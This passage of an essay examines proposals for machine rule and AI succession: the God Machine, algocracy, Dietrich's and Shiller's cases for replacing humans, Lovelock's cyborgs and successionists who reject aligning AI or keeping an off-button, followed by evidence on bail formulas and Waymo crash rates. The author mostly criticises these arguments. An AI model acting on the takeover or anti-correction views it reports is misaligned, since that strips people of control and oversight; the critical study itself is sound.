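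Persson and Savulescu raise the possibility that the machine might malfunction and "wreak havoc on human lives". They answer it only by comparing the machine with God. Believers trust God because they think he is perfectly good, but a God who lets people torture children may not be, so the machine might be more reliable. They use the same comparison to address privacy. Nobody complains that an all-knowing God violates their right to privacy, they say, so perhaps there is no such right for the machine to violate.

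This might trouble a believer who is happy for God, but not a machine, to read her mind. It does not show how often the machine would go wrong. Suppose it judges one intention a day in each of 8 billion people, or about 2.9 trillion a year. If it mistook one harmless intention in a billion for a murderous one, it would wrongly change about 2,900 minds a year, and at one in a million it would wrongly change 2.9 million. Either error rate might be acceptable if it meant an end to murder, but nobody could find out what the rate was, because people do not notice when the machine intervenes.

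The machine might also stop pursuing the aims that its makers gave it. Harris argues that any machine worthy of the name would have to think for itself, so nobody could rely on it to follow a program. He imagines it making all future children blind and incapable of sexual pleasure because it has decided that the pleasures of sight and sex lead people into temptation. The example is far-fetched, but the computer in the 2012 story does develop itself and choose which acts to block. Savulescu and Persson do not explain what would limit it to blocking a short list of acts.

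Harris's argument is weaker when he accuses Persson and Savulescu of contradicting themselves by defending both better moral motivation and a machine that makes some wrongs impossible. They answer this charge in *Enharrisment* by saying that these are two different things, and that only the first is moral enhancement. But in 2008 they had written that enhancement should be strong enough to "ensure" that nobody used weapons of mass destruction to cause large-scale harm, and better motivation can only make such harm less likely. A guarantee would require something like the God Machine, with all its problems.

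### From one mind to a whole society

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that the God Machine would make people unfree even if it hardly ever intervened. In *Better living through chemistry*, he relies on the political theorist Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination. On this view, people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their lives as he pleases, even if he never does. A slave whose kindly master lets her do what she likes is still unfree, because he could stop her at any time.

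A defender could reply that the God Machine does not interfere arbitrarily, since it follows a fixed list. Pettit does not think laws dominate people who can control and contest them. Review by an elected assembly would therefore partly answer Sparrow's objection, but the permanent lists would not, because nobody could contest them.

A government trying to stop climate change could dominate people without reading their minds. It could ration flights, meat and heating, and use AI to catch anyone who took more than their share. In *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021), Mark Coeckelbergh asks whether the danger of climate change could justify this kind of authoritarian rule. The title refers to *Leviathan* (1651), in which Thomas Hobbes argued that people should submit to a powerful ruler because life without one would be violent and short. The same argument might justify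 submitting to a ruler who protects the climate, if a ruined climate would be as bad as Hobbes's war of all against all.

Coeckelbergh rejects authoritarian rule, but he does not think defending people's right to be left alone is enough. If freedom only means that nobody interferes, every limit on emissions reduces it, and people seem to have to choose between their freedom and the planet. He argues for a positive and relational idea of freedom, which includes having the conditions for a good life and depends on other people and the natural world. On this view, a farmer whose land has turned to desert is not very free, even if nobody tells him what to do.

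This shows that a limit on emissions can add to freedom as well as reduce it. But an authoritarian ruler could likewise claim that his rations give people the freedom that really matters. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in 1958 that tyrants could use positive ideas of freedom in this way. To guard against this, Coeckelbergh would give people a share in making the rules and use AI to help them take part. His case against the green ruler depends more on this participation than on his definition of freedom, since a ruler could accept the definition and still ignore the people.

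In *Climate change and the political pathways of AI* (2023), Coeckelbergh and the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra discuss this problem as a dilemma between technocracy and democracy. Technocracy is attractive because experts and their machines might act before the damage becomes irreversible, while voters may take decades to agree. A compromise that lets voters choose the goals and machines choose the means would still leave value judgments to the machines, because choosing the means also involves values, as it did at the reservoir. For example, voters who agree to halve emissions must still decide whether to close a coal mine or tax commuters.

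### Decisions that nobody can contest

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that rule by algorithm, which he calls "algocracy", threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, meaning their right to bind people who disagree with them. He models his argument on a problem the philosopher David Estlund raised about rule by the wise. If some political decisions really are better than others, and some people are better at finding them, it can seem that those people should be in charge. Danaher notes that the same reasoning might favour algorithms.

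But he thinks legitimacy also requires that people be able to take part in decisions and understand the reasons for them. Suppose a ministry cuts a skipper's quota from 50 tonnes to 30. If an official based the cut on a survey of fish stocks, the skipper can ask where the survey ships went and perhaps show that they missed the main shoal. If the cut came from a program that found a pattern in ten thousand measurements, the official may be able to tell him only that the program has a good record. Even if the program is right, the skipper has no way to argue with its decision.

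Danaher considers two responses. People could resist by refusing to use such systems for public decisions, but they would then give up whatever good the systems do. Or they could accommodate the systems, for instance by having humans review the results or by improving people's ability to understand them. He doubts that either response would succeed without risking other things people value about how they make decisions together.

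Danaher may be too pessimistic, because some algorithms are as easy to check as the reservoir's published weights. Human government can also be hard to understand. Few taxpayers could explain the tax code, but they can hire somebody who can, and a court can make the tax office explain its decisions. Danaher's objection is therefore strongest against systems that even experts cannot explain. The God Machine is an extreme case, since people would not know that it had made a decision for them, let alone why.

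### People who are already less free

Defenders of the machine can answer the objection from freedom by arguing that the harms it would prevent also take away other people's freedom. A child with asthma who lives beside a busy road may have to stay indoors when pollution is high, and she never agreed to the traffic. People born on a low-lying island in 2080 may not be able to live there. They have no vote today, and the drivers and voters who decide for them have an interest in deciding against them. "Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine" argues similarly that a murderer's freedom counts for little beside his victim's life.

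This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that leaving people alone reduces nobody's freedom. It supports fairly strict limits on pollution, but it does not show that a machine should set them. An elected government could close the road to lorries or tax fuel, and the child would breathe the same cleaner air. A defender of machine control also has to show that governments will not act, or will not act soon enough, and that the machine will. The record gives some support to the first claim, though governments did eventually protect the sei whale.

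The unborn islanders would not control the machine either. Somebody alive today would have to decide how much the islanders' interests count, and would face the same temptation to favour the living. The child beside the road is better placed, because she can complain about the fumes now and vote when she grows up, as long as elected people still make the decisions.

### Whether people would agree to it

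Part of the objection would disappear if people chose to be governed by machines. In their 2019 *European Tech Insights* survey, researchers at IE University in Spain found that about a quarter of Europeans favoured letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, they asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Of the Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour.

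In 2021, support reached 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, but 69 per cent of people in Britain and 60 per cent in the United States opposed the idea. The two surveys asked different questions, so they do not show that support doubled in two years. The 2021 survey asked about giving an AI some of the seats in a parliament, where it could lose a vote. The earlier one asked about an AI that makes important decisions about running the country, which sounds more like a ruler. The 2021 question also offered people fewer politicians, which some may have wanted anyway. Both surveys came before ChatGPT, when few people had used a language model, so opinion may have changed a lot since.

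Even a large majority could not consent for the people who disagreed. In Spain, a third of the people in the survey did not support the idea, and they would still have had to obey the AI. The losing side in a democratic election must also obey the winners, and it usually accepts this because it may win the next one. Voters who had given an AI a few seats could take them back at a later election, but voters who had chosen the God Machine could not remove it if it had put itself on the list of things that nobody may change.

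## The case for machines as our moral successors

Humans would still exist under the God Machine, even if they came to regret it. Eric Dietrich thinks they should build machines better than themselves and then let their own species die out. He thinks these machines would leave the planet in peace because they would be good. James Lovelock thought machines would take over in any case and that people should welcome it. He expected the machines to keep the planet cool because they could not survive the heat.

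### Dietrich's duty to make way

People have a duty to become more moral, argues Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0* (2011), although they have no duty to get better at mathematics or music. By falling short in morality they do horrible things to each other and to animals, and nobody should do horrible things. His argument continues like this:

1. People ought to keep improving morally, so that they harm as few living things as possible.
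2. Evolution has given them dispositions that stop them far short of this.
3. Machines could have what is best in people, such as art and science, without those dispositions.
4. Once such machines exist, humanity has no good reason to carry on.
5. So people should build the machines and then bring about their own extinction.

For step 2, Dietrich describes evolved preferences for kin, for one's own group and for mating. He traces child abuse to the preference for kin, because he says the best predictor of abuse is whether the child has a stepfather. A male langur monkey that takes over a troop likewise kills the infants its predecessor fathered. Dietrich traces racism to the preference for one's own group and rape to the preference for mating. Savulescu and Persson also blame evolution for people's moral limits, but they hope medicine might loosen them, while Dietrich thinks the limits are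 part of being human.

Other scholars dispute some of these explanations, especially the one for rape, which Dietrich calls either an adaptation for mating or a by-product of such adaptations. But even if we know how a behaviour originated, we can't infer how common it must be. Reading is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, and whole countries have learned to read within a few generations. Murder is at least ten times rarer in western Europe than it was in the Middle Ages, though people's genes have hardly changed. Dietrich himself points out that slavery, which whole societies accepted 150 years ago, is now illegal everywhere, though still widespread. There may be a limit to how good people can become, but nobody knows what it is.

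In his earlier essay, *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), Dietrich adds the damage humans do to other species and compares humans to asteroids. He cites biologists who thought up to 20 per cent of species could disappear within 30 years. Nineteen of those years have passed, and the IUCN lists far fewer species as extinct than as threatened. The harm is still grave, but Dietrich's three preferences explain only some of it, since the skippers in the fishery, for example, overfish without hating anyone.

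### Getting sympathy for free

Dietrich thinks a machine would need sympathy as well as intelligence to be good, since there are plenty of intelligent, evil people. He describes moral growth as a "Copernican turn", after the astronomer who argued that the Earth was not the centre of the universe. A child learns that other people have hopes and fears like hers, and concludes that since she matters, they matter too.

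Sympathy is a feeling, so only a conscious machine could have it. Dietrich admits that nobody knows how brains produce consciousness, but he does not think engineers need to know. He argues that people are conscious machines made of meat, so a machine built with human-level intelligence would almost certainly be conscious without further engineering. Sympathy would then come from the Copernican turn, which the machine would complete at once. It would know that slavery was wrong as soon as it considered it, and it would be too moral to kill the people who built it.

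People are both intelligent and conscious, so the two can occur together. But this does not show that everything intelligent is conscious, just as the existence of birds does not show that everything that flies has feathers.

The next step seems circular. Dietrich says early in the paper that reason alone cannot explain the Copernican turn and that sympathy is part of it, but later he says the turn produces the sympathy. He may mean that a little sympathy starts the process and then grows, but engineers would still have to supply the first of it. Understanding that other people have hopes and fears does not guarantee sympathy, since a swindler can understand a widow's hopes and fears and use them to empty her bank account.

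In 2007, Dietrich suggested programming the machines with humanity's best moral theories, or working out the algorithms of the human mind and removing those behind its worst behaviour. It might be hard to remove only the bad parts, because the preference for kin that he blames for the abuse of stepchildren also makes parents get up when a baby cries. The best moral theories also conflict, and Dietrich expects that his machines, like philosophers today, would not know whether morality depends on the results of an act or on the act itself. Two benevolent machines could therefore disagree about whether to cull one species to save three others.

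Dietrich also addresses the objection that the machines would be good but dull. On this view, they would inherit a finished scientific picture of the world and never wonder whether thunder was a god, so they might feel no awe and create no art. Dietrich replies that consciousness and free will would puzzle the machines as much as they puzzle us, and that the machines would become philosophers. This may well be right if the machines are conscious.

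### A machine's ancestors

Step 3 assumes that a machine without our evolutionary past would lack the faults that come from it. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes the same point about today's technology. He argues that evolution was indifferent to morality, while developers build AIs with moral directives in mind, so there is less of a limit on how compassionate or honourable AIs could be. He thinks AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people.

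A machine has no genes to pass on, and so no inherited reason to favour relatives, but language models learn from the writing of people who did have such reasons. A model that learns to predict a propagandist's next sentence learns how people despise foreigners, even though it belongs to no tribe. It also learns from the speeches of people who campaigned against slavery, and its developers then train it to behave more like them. Researchers have to measure the values that result, because they can't be inferred from the machine's lack of ancestors.

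Machines could also acquire an evolutionary past. Lovelock expected his machines to arise by Darwinian evolution, and said in BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock* that the organism with the most offspring succeeds in every realm of life, probably including that of machines. Suppose most machines share electricity fairly and increase their numbers by 10 per cent a year, while one machine in a hundred favours its own copies and they increase by 20 per cent. The selfish kind would be in the majority after 53 years. The preference for kin that Dietrich objects to in humans would then have reappeared in machines. He could ask the builders to ban selfish copying, but after the builders had died out, the machines would have to enforce the ban themselves.

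### Imperfect neighbours

Even if the machines were better than people, step 4 would still need a reason why the worse of two species should disappear. Nobody thinks a selfish man should give up having children because his neighbour is a saint. He should behave better, and the neighbour might help him. Machines wise enough to replace people might also be wise enough to live beside them and stop them from doing the worst things. Dietrich could answer that people would still do harm, but the duty to do less harm applies to machines as well. He concedes that his machines would not be morally perfect, so they would have to make way for better machines as soon as they could build them.

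*Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains a blunter defence of humanity, which holds that people are entitled to protect themselves and their descendants even if somebody has proved that something else would be "more optimal". A reader objected that the staff of AI companies could use the same reasoning to ignore arguments against their work. But building dangerous machines puts other people's lives at risk, while a family's refusal to die out does not.

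### Shiller's better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives a more careful argument, which does not depend on how wicked people are. Shiller argues that human lives are far from the best possible because people age, fall ill and want things they cannot have. He assumes that engineers will one day create artificial minds that can fall in love and write novels, without human vices or ailments such as joint pain. Because land, energy and materials are limited, he concludes that once artificial lives would be much better than human ones and use resources more efficiently, humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the resources to them.

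The argument rests on a puzzle about future people. If a government closes its coal mines, some miners move away, marry different people and have different children. After a century, hardly anyone alive would have existed if the mines had stayed open. Likewise, a woman born into a hotter world cannot complain that open mines made her worse off, because she would not have been born if they had closed. Most people still think it wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller infers that it matters how well future lives go, whoever lives them. If so, he argues, people also have reason to make the future much better when this requires little sacrifice from them, even if other beings will live in it.

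One objection is that preventing bad lives matters more than creating good ones. A couple have a strong reason not to conceive a child who would be in constant pain, but no similar duty to conceive a happy one. Shiller replies that almost every large policy will do some harm in the far future. If only the harms counted, nearly all such policies would be wrong, so the benefits must count too. This is a good reply, but it shows only that the benefits count for something. A railway's benefits to people in 2126 can outweigh the harm it does to others then, but this doesn't give anyone a reason to replace the people who benefit.

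Shiller also considers improving people instead of replacing them. He thinks starting from scratch would be easier, and notes that even perfect humans would need a great deal of food and farmland. He suggests keeping a token number of people in small communities to satisfy those who value diversity. He acknowledges that readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

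He rules out force and suicide, and would let humanity die out gradually over generations. He also says he is not claiming that anyone should be barred from having natural children. But then a small minority could prevent the extinction unless somebody stopped them from having children. If 99 per cent of people had no children, and the other 1 per cent and their descendants averaged three children per couple, the population would return to its present size in about twelve generations.

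### Who is better off when people are gone

Human extinction would end road deaths, but nobody would call that a success for road safety. A safer junction lets a girl who would have died in a crash grow up, while extinction prevents the crash but leaves no girl to grow up. If harm is all that counts, extinction looks like a complete success, which is a good reason to count the lives people enjoy as well.

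People who are never born do not benefit from avoiding harm. A defender can say that a world with fewer crimes is better even if it is better for nobody in particular. That is a respectable view in philosophy, and Shiller needs something like it. But anyone who supports machine control in order to make people safer has no reason to support this version of the argument.

Other animals are more plausible beneficiaries. With the farmers gone, a numbat could go on living in a forest they would have cleared, provided the machines left it alone. Shiller suggests returning much of the Earth to nature, yet in a footnote he says it is about as plausible that people should eradicate all animal life and give the resources to artificial creatures. He reasons that wild animals' lives are often desperate and that his machines could use the space better.

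The machines themselves could benefit only if they have experiences. Reviewing *Novacene* for UnHerd, the science writer Tom Chivers warns that very capable machines might not be conscious, and could colonise the galaxy with no one there to enjoy it. He calls this "a Disneyland with no children", a phrase from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Even if the machines were conscious, replacing people with them would not improve anyone's life, as curing a patient does. Suppose a valley could support either a thousand people whose lives rate 60 out of 100 or a thousand machines whose lives rate 90. If the machines replaced the people, no individual's life would go from 60 to 90.

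Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that doing so could make the lives of people alive today more meaningful, partly by ensuring that human-like lives continue after they die. A composer, for example, may care whether anyone will play her music in 300 years. This gives her a reason to create artificial descendants, but just as much reason to want human ones alongside them.

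### Lovelock's common enemy

Lovelock's argument does not depend on goodness. The British scientist was behind the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth's living things, air, rocks and oceans as a single system that keeps itself fit for life. In 1983 he and Andrew Watson made a computer model called Daisyworld to show how this could happen without anyone planning it, as the London Review of Books' *Our Cyborg Progeny* explains. Black daisies absorb heat and thrive while the imaginary planet is cold. As its sun grows hotter, white daisies spread instead and cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The temperature stays steady even though no daisy acts to help the others.

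In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock expected machines to take over some of this work. He called them cyborgs, self-sufficient beings made of engineered materials and descended from today's AI. They would think thousands of times faster than people. According to Powell's *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (2019), neither cyborgs nor people could tolerate temperatures much above 50 °C, so both would want to stop the planet from overheating. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), a Nautilus extract from the book, Lovelock writes that people and machines will not go to war, because "initially at least" the cyborgs will need the organic world to regulate the climate.

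Relying on shared interests avoids Dietrich's problem of building sympathy. Two farmers who hate each other will still repair the dyke that protects both their fields. Today's machines also depend on people, who mine the metals for their chips and repair their power lines. But a shared interest protects each side only while both have it, and it doesn't stop one side from harming the other in other ways.

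Machines and living things could also share an upper temperature limit without needing the same climate. The Earth's surface now averages about 15 °C. At an average of 40 °C, Lovelock's cyborgs would be within their limit, but most of the crops people eat would be dead. The limit itself is doubtful, since the chips in many laptops run hotter than 50 °C, and a machine could cool its own building instead of the planet.

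Lovelock suggested that if the cyborgs wanted to cool the planet, they could put up mirrors to reflect sunlight, so they might not need plants to do it. Chivers asks what would stop machines this powerful from removing the atmosphere, or from turning the whole Earth into memory banks and processors. Lovelock's answer was that plants would be needed to turn sunlight into energy and food, but he also imagined cyborgs replacing plants with solar-powered equivalents. The cyborgs would not need oxygen, and without green plants its level would fall until people could not breathe. Lovelock wrote that "eventually, organic Gaia will probably die."

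It is even less clear why the cyborgs would need people. Meehan Crist, the London Review's critic, wonders whether they would keep people for nostalgic reasons. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that people serve Gaia more through their intelligence than through their metabolism, but the cyborgs would be more intelligent than people. He also thought people might end up as exhibits, like the plants at Kew Gardens. But if the cyborgs kept people out of fondness, as a botanist might keep an orchid, the argument would depend on kindness, which it was supposed to do without.

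The cyborgs might not be in a hurry to cool the Earth, either. The sun will not become too hot for life for several hundred million years, and a century might feel like a million years to a being that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person. In Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, Lovelock says cyborgs may not worry about something so distant. Warming from greenhouse gases is much more urgent, but by the time cyborgs exist, they might have other ways to protect themselves from it.

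Watson, who built Daisyworld with Lovelock, later doubted that planets with life normally regulate their climate. The Earth may be a planet whose climate happened to stay stable long enough for observers to evolve. If so, we can't rely on climate self-regulation to keep humans and machines at peace.

Lovelock was predicting a takeover more than recommending one, and Chivers's main complaint is that Lovelock treats it as inevitable. People who believe that may stop trying to influence what the machines are like, even though their builders will have a great deal of influence.

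### Worthy successors

Some people who work on AI now defend succession openly. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025, compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did wrong. He responds to the prospect of AIs wiping out humanity by saying he doesn't think there is "anything sacred about human DNA", according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

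Most parents would refuse to press the button, but they would also call the police if their adult son attacked them with a knife. People can object to the killing of humanity without thinking DNA is sacred. Murder is wrong because of what it takes from the victim, and it would be just as wrong if people had a different molecule in their cells.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella says the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He held a symposium on the idea in a $30 million mansion, according to a June 2025 report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. His definition gives ordinary people a veto only if "you" means everybody, rather than the guests at the symposium.

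Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a gathering of such successionists, according to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, though attending does not mean they agreed. Some successionists think it is wrong even to align AIs with human values, because AIs could become our moral superiors. They are right that human values have often been bad, but people can judge whether an AI is a moral superior or a confident fanatic only by using their own values, corrected by reflection.

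Bentham's Bulldog makes a more moderate case, which does not require anyone to die out. He wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions, but only after they have shown that they are not scheming, are good at philosophy and have stable preferences. They should also be far more intelligent than people, have a good record in smaller matters such as running a company, and be willing to change their values for good reasons. He suggests that people could keep control of nearby resources while AIs direct what happens in distant space.

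He guesses that a future guided by a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the best possible future. He expects an unguided future if people stay in charge, and guesses that it would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the compromise. If both guesses are right, a future under human control would have less than 1 per cent of the value of the best one. He gives reasons for these guesses, but nobody has a way to measure the value of a future.

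His conditions are sensible, but they are hard to combine. If the AIs' values can change after the handover, their good record beforehand is weaker evidence of what they will do later. He also expects people to disbelieve or ignore AIs that give them the right moral answers. If people are such poor judges of moral answers, they will also have trouble judging which AI to trust.

One way he proposes to hand over power is to give political rights to digital minds, which could become so numerous that they made nearly all decisions. He compares this to each generation gradually taking over from the last. But parents cannot choose their children's opinions, whereas a company could copy one model ten billion times and outvote humanity with a single point of view.

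*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea appeals to people who build AI because they know the arguments that their work is dangerous and also want to think of themselves as good. If they believe AI will be a worthy heir, they can see themselves as heroes even if humanity loses. This may be true of some builders, but it does not make their arguments wrong, and Shiller can reply that his critics are biased in favour of their own species.

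The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who rejects the idea, says in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* that few people hold it, but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Shiller wanted humanity to give way to machines by choice, over many generations, but a few companies could build the successors much sooner, without asking people who would rather have human descendants.

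## Whether automated decisions have reduced harm to people

No machine has yet governed a country, so the evidence for step 3, the claim that machines would decide with less harm, comes from smaller decisions. Researchers have compared formulas with clinicians and judges, and have counted crashes involving self-driving cars. These decisions can still put people in hospital or in jail, and machines do better in some of them.

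### Formulas against experts

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a simple formula, and the clinicians were rarely more accurate. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, reviewed 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which experts and a formula each tried to predict the same outcome, such as whether a patient would fall ill again or a prisoner would reoffend. A formula here means any procedure that always gives the same answer for the same facts, and many were short enough to work out by hand.

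The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experience did not help the experts much, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person.

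Experts seem to be good at collecting information but bad at combining it. A psychiatrist may give great weight to a past suicide attempt on Monday and less on Friday, while a formula gives it the same weight every day. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and his co-author describe a similar inconsistency in courts, where judges vary widely in how they treat the same type of defendant, and a single judge's decisions vary from day to day.

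Meehl also described a case in which an expert should overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does most weeks, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. However, experts often mistake ordinary cases for exceptions like this one, and overrule formulas for reasons that turn out not to matter.

These studies are good evidence that formulas predict well, but most of them only compared predictions on paper and didn't let the formulas make decisions. Predicting exactly which patients will relapse doesn't prevent relapses unless the hospital treats those patients.

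### Whom to keep in jail

American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends heavily on a prediction, which makes it a good test for a machine. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a program on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to estimate the chance that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The program used the defendant's age, criminal record and current charge, but not race.

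The judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the program rated as the riskiest 1 per cent. Of those released, 56.3 per cent failed to appear and 62.7 per cent were arrested again. Stricter judges seemed to pick their extra detainees from all levels of risk and did not start with the riskiest people.

To show that the program would have done better, the researchers had to solve a selection problem. They could see what released defendants did, but if the program recommended releasing a man whom a judge had jailed, they could not know whether he would have come to court.

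Their main solution relied on differences in leniency among judges who see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge sees 100 people, jails 10 and releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. A stricter judge sees 100 similar people, jails 20 and releases 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. The researchers let the program choose ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, and they know how those ten behaved because the judge released them. If six of the ten failed to appear, the remaining 80 include 12 people who failed to appear, three fewer than among the 80 the stricter judge released.

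In the real data, stricter judges could have reduced crime by the same amount while jailing only 48.2 per cent as many extra people, if they had chosen those people by predicted risk. In a simulation where the program made all the decisions, crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. The program could do this while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

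These larger figures are less certain, because they include people whom even lenient judges jailed. The researchers assumed that such people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If a judge jailed a man because he had threatened a witness in the corridor, and the threat wasn't in his file, the program would underestimate his risk. The gains held up under fairly pessimistic assumptions about such missing information. However, "crime" in these two figures means failing to appear in court, which New York law required judges to consider but which most people would think less serious than burglary.

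### What judges did with the scores

The New York program ran only in a simulation, but many American courts already give judges a risk score, usually from a simpler formula. Judges can ignore the score. In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider the scores. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges there changed how they set bail but then drifted back towards their old habits. Releases rose only slightly, and missed court dates and crime before trial also rose slightly.

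The judges might have done better to follow the formula. Economists studied decisions in a large American city where judges overruled it, and compared judges with the formula at the same release rate so that a judge did not look bad merely for being lenient. About nine in ten judges did worse than the formula would have done. The rest did better, so banning overruling would prevent their good decisions as well as the other judges' bad ones.

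In Dane County, Wisconsin, however, replacing the judge with a formula would have made decisions about cash bail less accurate. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found this by analysing an experiment in which researchers randomly chose the cases where the judge would see the formula's risk score. Seeing the scores did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and a language model also did worse than the judge. The programs, judges and measures of accuracy all differed from those in New York, so the two sets of findings do not contradict each other, but they do mean that a program's success in one court is a poor reason to trust a different program in another.

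Judges also have a reason to be harsh that has little to do with skill. A judge's mistake is easy to see when she releases someone who then attacks another person, but not when she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. The economist Alex Albright, whose work the Minneapolis Fed describes, argues that this difference may push people towards harsh decisions, and that an algorithm can influence them by recommending an action as well as by predicting a risk. A judge who follows a recommendation to release someone has an excuse if it goes wrong. That may reduce needless jailing, though it also makes it less clear who is to blame.

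### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Driverless cars are a better test of delegation. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its staff can give a car extra information in a confusing situation, but the software makes the driving decisions without anyone approving or vetoing them.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million miles of this driving. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who wrote it, work for Waymo, but they used crash reports that the company must file with the American road safety regulator. Crashes with serious injuries were 85 per cent rarer than for human drivers, with the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo researchers had already found an 80 per cent lower rate of injury crashes over the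 first 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types.

Newer figures from Waymo cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance.

No group of human drivers made the same journeys as Waymo's cars, so the benchmark has to be estimated. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They then add an estimate of unreported crashes, because American drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of crashes in which someone is hurt. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56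 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74 per cent.

An outside check is valuable because a company may choose a benchmark that favours it. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide one in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, which they have submitted to a journal. They read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars between 2021 and 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 per cent of the crashes met this standard, as many of the rest were scrapes. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met it, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

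San Francisco shows how much the benchmark can vary. Waymo credits human drivers there with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and his colleagues arrive at 1.27, because they count the whole urban area and add nothing for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark is more than five times as high, but its cars still come out well ahead on either one, by 90 per cent or 76 per cent. (The two groups also count Waymo's own crashes differently.)

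Waymo's advantage comes partly from having fewer people to hurt, since nearly half of its cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Empty cars cannot explain most of the advantage, because airbags, which go off whether or not anyone is inside, also went off far less often than in human-driven cars. A study of 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent models, so better brakes in new cars do not explain the advantage either.

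The benchmark includes drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing an average driver with a Waymo, but it does not show that the car is better than a sober person who is paying attention. Waymo's figures are also weak evidence about the rest of the world, because they come from five American urban areas with little snow, while most road deaths occur in poorer countries.

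Deaths are still too rare to compare. The human drivers in the IIHS data were in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so they would have had about 1.1 over the distance that Waymo's cars covered. Waymo's cars had none, but even if they were exactly as deadly as human drivers, there would have been a one-in-three chance of that result. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, and Waymo says it still has too few miles to judge deaths separately.

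Cheap rides might also put more cars on the road. If each Waymo ride replaced a car journey, people would have to travel more than five times as far before the number of injuries rose. But any ride that replaces a train journey adds a little danger.

Waymo's record also doesn't show how safe its competitors' cars are. General Motors' Cruise stopped its driverless service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Outsiders can't compare Cruise's crash rate with Waymo's because companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

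Waymo's cars also make mistakes that few human drivers would. In 2025, they repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases, including one in which a student was crossing the street. Waymo said it had updated the software in every affected car by November 2025, but most of the violations the regulator was reviewing came after that date. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

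When the police fine a driver for illegally passing a school bus, other drivers carry on as before. A fault in Waymo's software affects some 3,000 cars at once, but a good repair would reach them all just as quickly.

### A debt from half a year's work

In 2015, the Australian government launched a welfare scheme, now known as Robodebt, that repeated one mistake hundreds of thousands of times. The scheme was meant to find people who had been paid too much. A program compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the yearly income on their tax returns. If the figures suggested an overpayment, the person received a debt notice, as The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* explains.

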